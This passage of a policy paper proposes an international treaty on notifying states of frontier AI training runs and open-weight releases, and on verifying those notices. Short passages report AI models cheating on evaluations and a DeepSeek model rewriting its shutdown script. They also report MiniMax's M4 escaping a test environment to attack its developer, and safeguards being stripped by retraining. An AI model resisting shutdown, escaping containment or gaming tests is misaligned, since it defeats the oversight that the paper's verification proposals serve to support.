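But the two shorter early periods also end before a finished model exists to test. A state that must reply by day 60 can comment only on a forecast and perhaps on some saved copies. The six-month period leaves recipients 33 days to study the test results, which arrive around day 120. A treaty could get almost the same result more directly by giving recipients 30 days after the full assessment arrives. Internal use would then begin on day 150, or on day 180 if a state with documented concerns obtained a single 30-day extension.

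The voluntary American review window of June 2026 is also thirty days, so a government that adopted both could run them at the same time.

### Updates and parallel tests

An early notice is only useful for this purpose if the state of origin keeps it current. According to the International Law Commission's commentary on the 2001 Articles, the duty to hand over available information covers data that appear after the first notice. Article 12 also requires the states to keep exchanging information while the activity continues. Neither provision settles whether new data extend the time for a reply.

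A developer could exploit that gap by sending a worrying test result on the last day. A simple rule would give recipients at least 14 more days after any update that raises the forecast danger, while routine changes of date or compute would not affect the deadline. Developers might also announce runs they have no firm plan to start, just to complete the waiting period early. To prevent this, a notice could lapse if training does not begin within, say, 90 days of the announced date.

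Parallel testing would save more time than either rule. If a foreign or international institute begins work on day 90, alongside the company, it will have a month of its own results by the time the assessment arrives. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an outside evaluation of GPT-5 before the model's release, in which an AI reviewer read the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected the approach to need considerable work as models improved.

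The institute would have to repeat some tests after post-training. Studies of how much a model helps human beginners are also hard to speed up, since adding computers does not make people learn faster. Testers should agree on those studies when the early notice arrives and recruit participants during training.

### One assessment for several models

Short review periods reduce the number of reviews open at once, but not the number of models to assess. Anthropic's last two public releases came about 77 days apart on average. If five developers kept that pace, a reviewing institute would have about twelve models under review at a time with a six-month period and about two with a 30-day period. In both cases it would have to complete about 24 assessments a year.

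A single assessment for a series of models would cut that number. The easiest case is a model that the company offers in two forms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's system card covers both. A foreign reviewer could also cover both in one assessment, as long as it treated the two sets of safeguards separately.

Covering future versions is more ambitious. The state of origin would describe the range of abilities it expects across the series, the safeguards and the conditions of use. Each new version within those limits would then need only a short confirmation. Environmental law has a loose parallel in "strategic" assessment, which deals with plans and programmes before anyone designs the individual projects. The United Nations' *Third Review of Implementation of the Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment (2016–2018)* (2021) examines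 how the Espoo Convention's protocol on such assessments has operated. Broad assessments can take longer, however. The Netherlands reported two to three years for transboundary assessments of plans, against one to two years for industrial projects.

AI models may also exceed the assessed range quickly. According to TechSpot, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. A June assessment that allowed for Fable 5's score to double would not have covered Fable 5.1. High science scores are not dangerous in themselves, but limits on dangerous abilities could be just as hard to set. A series assessment should therefore stop applying as soon as a version exceeds the stated limits, whatever the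 company calls that version, and should expire after a fixed period even if none does.

### Small changes

The same scores show why a fast track cannot rely on version numbers. Version 5.1 did more than twice as well as version 5 on the science test, even though the change in number looks minor.

Parties to the Espoo Convention have had a similar problem with the term "major change". Croatia treated a 30% change as major. Estonia's test was whether the project needed an amended permit, while Germany used legal thresholds or looked at each case. A 30% rule is easy to apply, but the result depends heavily on the measure. If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 90% to 99%, its score has increased by only 10%, but its failure rate has fallen by 90%, from 10% to 1%.

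Each new version should be compared with the last version that went through a full assessment. Two successive improvements of 25% compound to 56%, so a developer could avoid full review indefinitely if each version were compared only with the one before it.

Capability tests alone would miss changes in safeguards. For example, if a company publicly released a model version it had reserved for vetted researchers, the risk might rise sharply even though the model's weights had not changed. A sensible fast track would admit a new version only if it reached no new danger threshold in the agreed tests, kept the existing safeguards, and was not released to a wider group of users. The state of origin would send the results, and recipients would have perhaps seven days to ask for a full review.

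### When nobody replies

Most recipients will have no comments on most models, and a treaty that required waiting for every reply would let the slowest ministry block a release without meaning to. Spain, for example, told UNECE that it had notified other states of two projects and that they either did not respond or did not want to be consulted. A draft decision for the Espoo parties, in UNECE (2008), encouraged neighbouring states to agree in advance on what happens when a notified state does not reply.

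Existing texts differ on what happens when a notified state does not respond. Under the UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), a state that does not respond in the specified time drops out of the rest of the procedure. Under the 2001 Articles, the lack of a response only ends the notifying state's wait, and the other state can still ask for consultation once the activity has begun.

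The Articles' version suits AI better because users often discover a model's abilities after release. The treaty should also state that silence is not approval, because otherwise a developer may advertise that governments raised no objection to a model they never examined. The reply period should start only when the secretariat has a record that the national contact point received the notice, so that a government isn't treated as silent about a notice it never got.

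### Too short for reviewers, too long for developers

Critics of short periods can point out that governments work slowly even with decades of practice. Ten EU countries told the European Commission that a lack of expertise, staff or resources had delayed their environmental assessments, making this the most common explanation for delays. Assessments also appeared to take longer on average than the 11.3 months reported in a 2010 study, although the two studies asked different questions. Poorer states would struggle more. When the International Law Commission proposed six months for replies about shared rivers, the AALCC, an Asian-African legal committee, thought the period reasonable but warned that many states might lack the resources to evaluate a project in time. If states may struggle to evaluate a dam in six months, a 30-day review of a frontier model could become a formality.

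Early notice answers part of this objection. In the calendar, recipients would know about the model 150 days before the full assessment arrived, and they could use that time to choose tests and find experts. Reviewers can also use AI to work faster. Deutscher reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to turn a famous proof into a form that a computer can check, while an earlier Anthropic model had taken 11 days. But a reviewer should be careful about relying on a model from the developer under review. Even six months would do little for a state with no AI specialists, which needs help from a competent institute.

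Developers have the opposite complaint, that long periods put the countries that comply at a disadvantage. If one country holds its best model back for six months and a rival outside the treaty does not, the rival gains the equivalent of 1.7 doublings at METR's current rate, and the first country may regret having joined.

A fixed delay is less damaging than this comparison suggests, as long as the company can keep working on its next model. Each release comes 30 days later than it would have, but the gap between releases stays the same. This argument is much weaker for a ban on internal use, because developers use their newest models to help build the next ones. Nobody outside the companies can say how much such a ban would slow development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but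 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The standstill would do less damage if it applied only to models that reach a listed danger threshold. Drafters could also let staff use a model under review for safety tests on a closed network, provided the model has no access to the company's code or training systems. A developer would still lose some time on its most capable models, which are the ones it least wants to delay.

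## Giving notice before model weights are published

A 30-day standstill would have lasted longer than the eleven days between the launch of Kimi K3 and the publication of its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the model online as a service on 16 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the weights by 27 July, and it uploaded them that day (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Moonshot could still have switched the model off before it published the weights, but nobody could afterwards.

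### What a late reply cannot undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair weak safeguards. Once it has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. The copy does not include the filters on the company's servers. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says users can remove these with further training, sometimes in minutes.

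The filters can greatly change how a model behaves. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them. Some models have few effective safeguards to remove. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites an analysis by the American and British governments which found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, although it was far less skilled at them than the top American models.

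Consultation after publication comes too late to change the model, though governments can still protect their own networks. MacCarthy thinks this view is too pessimistic, because most people download weights from a few platforms or run them on rented servers, and the law can reach those companies. Hardware also limits who can run some models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. An engineer at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little because few people could run such models at a threatening scale.

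These obstacles will stop casual users, but not a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group that can rent chips. They also weaken with time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within about a year.

### Why a compute threshold can miss these models

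Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both open-weight models date from 2025, and both are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are larger, but not by much. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens, so by the usual formula:

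pre-training compute ≈ 6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 3.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

V4-Pro would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with only 6% more training compute, so post-training may have pushed it over. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot also used 32 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, the training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
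|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from the developer's figures |
| Kimi K3 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Calculated, with an assumed number of tokens |

Kimi K3 would have had to be trained on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in South Korea, California, New York and Illinois. A treaty with that threshold would probably not have required notice of any model in the table.

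These models are still close to the frontier. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148 on its index of general capability and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and took perhaps eleven times as much compute. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the closed frontier. For hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven.

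At that pace, an open-weight model as skilled at hacking as Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, was due in October or November. In early December the Chinese company MiniMax announced its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests M4 escaped from a closed test environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company left some abilities out of the general release and offers them only to selected Chinese research institutions.

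Governments that monitor closed models already have a rough forecast of what open models will soon be able to do. They don't know which model will be published, when, or which of its safeguards will still work afterward. Planned publication is a good trigger for companies to supply this information, because they know about it in advance. A capability test can then separate the dangerous models from the rest.

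### Staged release in practice

*Policy approaches*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, lists official review of a model's licence before publication as one option for the government, perhaps as part of a staged release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. The most detailed scheme in use comes from the developer DeepSeek, which published a policy on 3 December 2026 requiring separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. The company will compare each model with its rivals in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

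| Result in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest downloadable model | Standard procedure |
| At least as strong as that model, but behind the leading closed ones | Analysis against the company's "red lines", safeguards, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by an ethics committee |
| Level with the leading closed models, or ahead | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

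Testing without guardrails is the right standard, because that is how an attacker would run the model. The relative scale is less convincing. A model weaker than one anyone can already download adds little danger, but both points of comparison change over time. Once any company publishes a dangerous model, weaker ones qualify for the standard procedure even if they are dangerous too. A model that needs a documented margin today might not need one in six months, only because closed models have improved. ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed limits. The policy as reported includes no notice to foreign governments.

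The Chinese government has encouraged publication so far. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping stressed the importance of open source in a July speech. Cheung and Wang attribute this partly to a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder told investors that China has 5% as much computing power as America. Publication lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. But Webster notes that the same speech called for security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

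Some Chinese proposals include advance filing. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court in May, the scholar Chen Bing suggested a simple filing for ordinary open models, and a security assessment and export controls for frontier ones. Under his proposal, developers would in principle not publish technology that affects national security. In October two ministries proposed controls on exports of AI hacking tools, with advance registration for some, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If either proposal became law, Beijing would have most of the information it needed to notify other states.

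MacCarthy reports that the United States' voluntary review apparently leaves out open-weight models, whether American or foreign. Moonshot did not submit Kimi K3 for review, according to *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum. Other countries' only warning was the company's launch announcement.

### The comparison with modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol requires notice and consent for imports such as modified seeds for planting, which, like published model weights, can multiply after release. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge a notice and 270 days from receipt to decide. Silence does not count as consent, and the country may refuse even when the science is uncertain.

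This works because a shipment has a destination and can wait at the border. An upload reaches every country at once, so requiring each country's consent would let any one of them stop publication everywhere. Keeping the file out also wouldn't protect a country that refused. A modified plant has to enter a country's fields to harm them, but someone can attack a country's hospitals with a model running abroad.

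A lesser-known part of the Protocol fits model weights better. When a country approves a modified crop for domestic use as food or animal feed, and the crop may be exported, it must inform the other parties within 15 days through a shared online register. It sends one notice to all of them and does not need their consent. For weights, the notice would have to come before they are published.

The Protocol also requires a state to warn affected countries, and consult them immediately, as soon as it knows of an unintended release that could cross a border and do significant harm to biodiversity. The warning describes the organism's traits, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible effects and a contact. The same list could be used almost unchanged to report stolen or leaked weights, with "abilities" replacing "traits". The United States, the largest grower of genetically modified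 crops, never joined the Protocol, so a similar treaty for AI could easily lack its most important member.

### The case for openness

Many countries value published weights mainly because nobody can recall them. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight because of an American directive. A ministry that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not face that risk and can keep its data in the country. It can also adapt the model to local languages, law and farming at a fraction of the cost of training one. Stauffacher argues that most states will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless they also get access to the technology, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty promised access to peaceful nuclear energy. Many poorer countries think that promise was poorly kept, so they may be wary of a notification treaty that slows publication and offers nothing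 in return.

Published weights also let outsiders examine a model without its developer's permission and give customers an alternative to a few expensive suppliers. A letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) argues for publishing weights on grounds of access and competition. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

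Some dependence remains even when models are open. The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. They would also depend on Chinese developers for the next version, though they could keep the one they have.

Supporters of open weights have reason to suspect that notice would become a veto in practice. A powerful state that learned of a release a month ahead could threaten sanctions, pressure the platform that hosts the files, or keep requesting tests until the developer gave up. American officials were already suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in the summer of 2026. The paperwork would burden universities and small companies most, because they have no staff to deal with foreign ministries.

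### Thirty days' notice and no right to block

A treaty could limit these dangers by making the wait short and automatic:

1. Before publishing weights, the developer tests the model without guardrails, and again after the kind of extra training an attacker could afford. A quick screening test exempts models that are clearly too weak to matter.
2. If the model reaches a fixed danger level on the treaty's list and is stronger in that respect than any model already available for download, its government notifies the secretariat at least 30 days before the upload.
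3. The secretariat sends every contact point the planned date, the type of danger and advice on protection. Qualified institutes receive the test results and access to the model.
4. Other governments may send documented concerns, which the state of origin must answer in writing before the upload.
5. The period ends on the announced date. Recipients cannot extend it, and the developer may publish whatever they have said.

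Using fixed danger levels avoids the moving scale in DeepSeek's policy. Comparing each model with those already available limits the number of notices, which matters because developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A model that reaches a danger level but adds nothing new would need only a one-line entry in a public register.

If Kimi K3 had met both conditions and China had sent the notice on the day of the launch, 16 July, Moonshot could have published the weights on 15 August, 19 days later than it did. A notice on 27 June would have caused no delay, but other governments would have known about the model 19 days before the public did.

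The value of the 30 days' notice depends on the danger. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. If software companies were warned of such a model, they could deliver updates faster or keep the details of a fix private until the update was ready. Notice would help much less against a model that gave real help with making a pathogen. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, but no country can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month.

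For a model like that, the state of origin should be able to refuse publication, even if other states cannot. Webster thinks China clearly has the means to do so. In the United States, the power could be challenged in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves, but still class restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a limit imposed before publication that American courts seldom accept. A 30-day wait that ends automatically would be easier to defend in court than a licence. The treaty could also require the state of origin to record, before the wait ends, whether it considered stopping the release and why it did not.

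## Protecting secrets and checking that notifications are true

If a company gives notice that it will publish a model's weights, anyone can check whether the file appears on the announced date. But a training run happens inside a guarded building, so other governments cannot see whether a notice of one is accurate, and the developer will often want to keep secret the details they would need to check it.

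### What the secrecy exception would leave

Article 14 of the 2001 Articles lets states withhold information to protect national security and commercial secrets. This exception suits a chemical plant, because the government can usually describe what might leak into the river without revealing the owner's process. With a frontier model, describing the danger often reveals the secret. For example, a forecast that a model will be very good at finding software flaws describes a risk to other states, but also reveals to competitors what the company is about to sell.

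The exception could therefore remove most of Example AI's notice. The United States could claim industrial secrecy for the compute, the data and the expected capability, and national security for the cluster and its defences. That would leave the developer's name, a contact and the dates, and the dates could be withheld too because they reveal a launch schedule. The state of origin must still provide as much information as it can, but it decides how much that is.

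A treaty could narrow the exception by listing entries that no state may withhold, such as the developer, the type of danger and the date of first use. It could also accept ranges instead of exact figures. A range such as "between 1 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP" gives a rival less information but still shows that the run crosses the threshold. A state that withheld anything else would have to name the entry and give its grounds for withholding it.

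Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff. They think it is worst when the information is very sensitive, when a check reveals more than it needs to, and when the other side's spies don't already know the information. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him. For AI, the tradeoff is mild when inspectors check that a large cluster exists, since satellites can already see it, but severe when they check the training methods used inside it.

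### Ways to reveal less

Tiered disclosure needs no new technology, but the states that get only a summary can't check it, and a rival among the states that get the full notice sees everything. A confidential recipient, such as the secretariat, could read the full notice and tell the other states whether it is complete, though the recipient would become a target for spies.

The secretariat would have fewer secrets to leak if it held a cryptographic commitment instead of the document. A commitment is a short string of characters, computed from the document, that doesn't reveal the contents but lets anyone later shown a document confirm that it is the same one. The United States could file a commitment to Example AI's full notice before training and reveal the notice only if a dispute arose. The company would have to add a long random number to the notice before computing the commitment, because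 otherwise a rival could guess a short entry by trying likely values. A commitment stops anyone from rewriting a false notice undetected after the truth comes out, but it doesn't show that the notice was true.

On-site inspectors can observe things directly, but they also remember details unrelated to their task. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software is better in this respect, because both sides can read all its code beforehand and limit what it reports. One such technique is confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a calculation so that even the machine's owner can't see it. For example, a developer can supply a model and a government can supply a secret test, with only the score released. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange.

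Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Ansari adds that the protection on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across many chips, as frontier training always is. For rivals, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The developer's machines would produce commitments during training. The developer would later bring the real data to the neutral centre, where software would confirm that it matches the commitments and run the agreed checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

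### Does a declared run match its description?

At present, other governments would mostly have to take the developer's word that a notification is true. Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing all relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a company had disclosed all its relevant runs. A notification treaty built on such rules would give more governments the same unchecked figures.

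Electricity offers a simple outside check. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, at about 10 megawatts. The 50,000 chips in Example AI's notice run at roughly an H100's speed, so over the 104 days of training they would use:

energy ≈ 50 megawatts × 24 hours × 104 days ≈ 125,000 megawatt-hours

If the company halved both its stated compute and its stated number of chips, the dates in the notice would still be consistent with those figures, but the electricity records would show about twice the use expected from them. An inspector would need to know the type of chip, since newer ones do more work for the same power. The inspector also couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would give false alarms.

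Measurements of chip and network activity reveal more. According to Ansari, software that used them to recognise AI training was right 95% of the time across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Ansari calls the method ready for cooperative settings, but Scher and Thiergart, who assume a well-resourced state is cheating, expect it to be difficult. Both views can be right, because the method would catch a careless company more easily than a determined government.

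The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* contains the proposal closest to a notification duty. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would verify the notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. The arrangement suits a start-up that rents its chips, but Example AI owns its cluster, so it would be verifying its own notice.

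A much stronger check is to repeat part of the training. The developer records the data used between one saved copy of the weights and the next. A verifier picks some of these intervals at random, reruns them and sees whether the weights come out the same. If a developer had falsified 10% of the intervals, and a rerun always exposed a false one, then checking 30 would catch at least one about 96% of the time:

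chance of detection = 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

That second condition is the weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the detection of code and data designed to fool a rerun among the unsolved problems. The verifier also needs the developer's code and data, so a neutral data centre is again needed.

Monitoring devices could reduce that need. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure power use and taps on the cables between chips. Inspectors could add some of these to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes commitments to all the data passing between a cluster and the outside world. Its device would sit at the data centre's outside connection, so nobody would have to modify individual chips.

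### Is there a run that nobody declared?

A state can't easily prove to inspectors that it has no data centres other than the ones it shows them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned this in Iraq, where it concentrated on inspecting individual facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The agency then began to consider everything it knew about a country.

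An undeclared run could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. In a known centre, inspectors can add up the chip time that declared work explains and see what is left. Even a small remainder matters. Suppose Example AI can account for 95% of its cluster's time over a year. At the 40% of full speed assumed for its declared run, the other 5% could provide:

unexplained compute ≈ 50,000 chips × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds × 5% × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

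That is enough for a run well above the EU's threshold, though below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

Hidden data centres are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look much like other commercial buildings. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice if a government actively concealed it.

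At the same 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 290 days to perform 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would therefore make hidden runs harder to catch.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than buildings, as does MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Few factories can make advanced chips, and developers can increasingly spread one run over several sites. But existing records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that it could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They estimate that around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work, twenty times as many as Example AI has.

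Avellar and Grunewald compare ways of locating chips to enforce American export controls, and suggest that the same methods could support an international agreement. They rate inspections as highly effective but invasive and costly. Inspectors also have to check that the machines work. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Video inspections cost less, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them lower because AI can now fake live footage convincingly.

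They rate two less familiar methods highly. In one, the authorities choose chips at random and ask their owner to hand them over within a day or two. This would cause little disruption, since data centres already replace about 0.45% of their chips each year. Avellar and Grunewald would have owners send the chips to an American embassy or similar office, so a treaty that included China would need a neutral place to send them.

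The other method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server whose location the authorities know. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. Militaries may still refuse to let a rival locate their chips. Harack and colleagues suggest specialised hardware that inspectors could monitor without learning exactly where it is. Neither a chip's location nor random returns would reveal what it had been computing.

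Staff might reveal violations through interviews or whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple but are unsure they would work, because the result depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart think such programmes are likely to be effective, while Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement rest on them alone. Caution seems right, particularly when some countries in the agreement are less free than others. An engineer in California who reports a hidden run risks less than one whose government treats the report as treason, so the programme would probably expose more violations in open societies.

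An employee's tip could supply the documented grounds for a request under a rule like article 11. The United Nations commentary describes such a request as asking for a "second look", and making one does not presume that the other government broke its duty. A request is therefore easier to make than an accusation, and it gives a government with nothing to hide a chance to explain a large new cluster.

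### Is a safety claim true?

Suppose Example AI states in its assessment that its model failed every test of a dangerous skill. Other governments would need to know that the company tested the right model, that nobody interfered, and that the tests could have detected the skill.

The easiest check is that the tested model is the one released. Testers can record a cryptographic commitment to the weights and compare it with one made from the released version. Further training changes the weights, so each version needs its own record, and filters outside the model need a separate check. Confidential computing can help prevent interference with the test. It also protects the test's contents, which may include dangerous knowledge and could let a developer train the model to pass.

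Hardware cannot fix a weak test. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluation is still in its early stages, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says researchers cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. Harack is more hopeful and suggests that developers could credibly show that their models will not lie to regulators in their written reasoning. This goes too far, because a confidential test can prove that a model did not lie in a thousand trials but cannot prove that it never will.

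Proving that a model lacks an ability takes far more evidence than proving that it has one, which a company can do with a single demonstration. Notices should therefore report specific results under stated conditions and avoid general assurances of safety, and checkers should prioritize notices that deny a danger.

After a model is released with promised safeguards, someone has to check that every copy runs with them. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult unless strong security keeps the weights in one closely monitored data centre.

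### Readiness, cost and intrusiveness

| Method | Readiness | Cost and intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Deployable now (Ansari) | Low, since providers already collect them |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection (Ansari) | Uses existing meters |
| On-site inspection | Possible immediately (Scher and Thiergart) | Costly and invasive (Avellar and Grunewald) |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Need little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Staff need protection from retaliation |
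| Location by signal delay | About a year (Avellar and Grunewald) | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year; not invasive |
| Devices near the chips | Perhaps several months (Harack and colleagues); open to circumvention without much more research (Baker and colleagues) | New equipment in each data centre |
| Rerunning parts of training | Needs research (Ansari) | Access to code and data on trusted computers |
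| Compute meters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread (Ansari) | New chips; strong objections over sovereignty |

The reports differ most about hardware. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They prefer separate devices to new features inside chips, because nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip without destroying it. Ansari accepts that chip-based methods are immature but wants more research money for them, because a treaty would need them most. The experts the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

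Part of the disagreement is about whose tampering the equipment must withstand. A seal that stops an ordinary company may not stop a government with its own chip laboratory. Ansari would accept equipment that shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than wait for equipment that nobody can break. This standard is sensible for notices because a broken seal would at least give other states grounds to ask questions.

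There is more agreement that today's methods depend on access. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors can often substitute for missing technology. A government that refuses inspectors must either wait for the hardware or accept less certainty.

### How much checking a notice needs

A notification treaty needs less certain verification than a ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code. A treaty that leaves research lawful needs few of them, and it doesn't need remote off-switches for chips, which many states would reject. Its verification work would be much smaller than that of the IAEA, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

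Missing a violation does less harm under a notification treaty than under a ban, where one secret success gives a state the forbidden model and may be all it needs. A state that skips a notice only hides a model it could have built openly, so the treaty can survive some missed violations if repeated cheating eventually comes to light. If each hidden run had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 67% after five runs and 89% after ten.

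States have accepted unverified promises before. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification procedure, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty by running a huge secret weapons programme. Governments that consider frontier AI decisive for their security will probably worry more about secret violations.

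The law gives some protection against false notices. An American company that lies to a federal agency about a planned training run risks prosecution, and a sealed copy of its full notice would make the lie easier to prove. A government that knowingly passed on the lie would breach the treaty. But the law deters companies more than governments, since a prosecutor is unlikely to charge a company for a false notice that its own government told it to write.

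Honest states could therefore end up worse off. Baker and colleagues warn that one-sided restraint can put a state at a strategic disadvantage. With notices, an honest state reveals its timetable and forecasts to a dishonest state that hides its own. States can limit the damage by sending only as much detail as they receive. Frequent notices let them respond this way quickly, but the response works only against cheating that somebody has detected.

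A reasonable starting point would be a short list of facts that no state may withhold, a sealed copy of the rest, electricity and chip records checked by the home regulator, and a right to request a second check. Rival states would also have to agree to some inspections of the largest clusters, because neither side will trust the other's regulator. A standstill would require more inspections, because a company that hid a training run during it could gain a month on its competitors.

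## Getting rival states to notify each other

Inspections and sealed records can help verify a notice, but they are no use if the United States and China never send one. Both could gain from exchanging notices, since each has hospitals and power grids that the other's models could help someone attack. But each notice burdens the sender and mostly benefits the recipient.

If a notice shows that an American company is ahead, China learns how fast it needs to move and what would be worth stealing. A notice showing that the company is behind weakens the American position in other talks, such as those on trade. Either way, thieves and saboteurs learn when a valuable set of model weights will exist. China might also tell its own companies to hurry, and it might send no notice in return.

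Some arguments for talking to a rival also give the rival good reason to say very little. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing. Chu wants the talks to continue because Washington can learn from them where Chinese AI is succeeding and failing, what China's vulnerabilities are, and how to exploit them.

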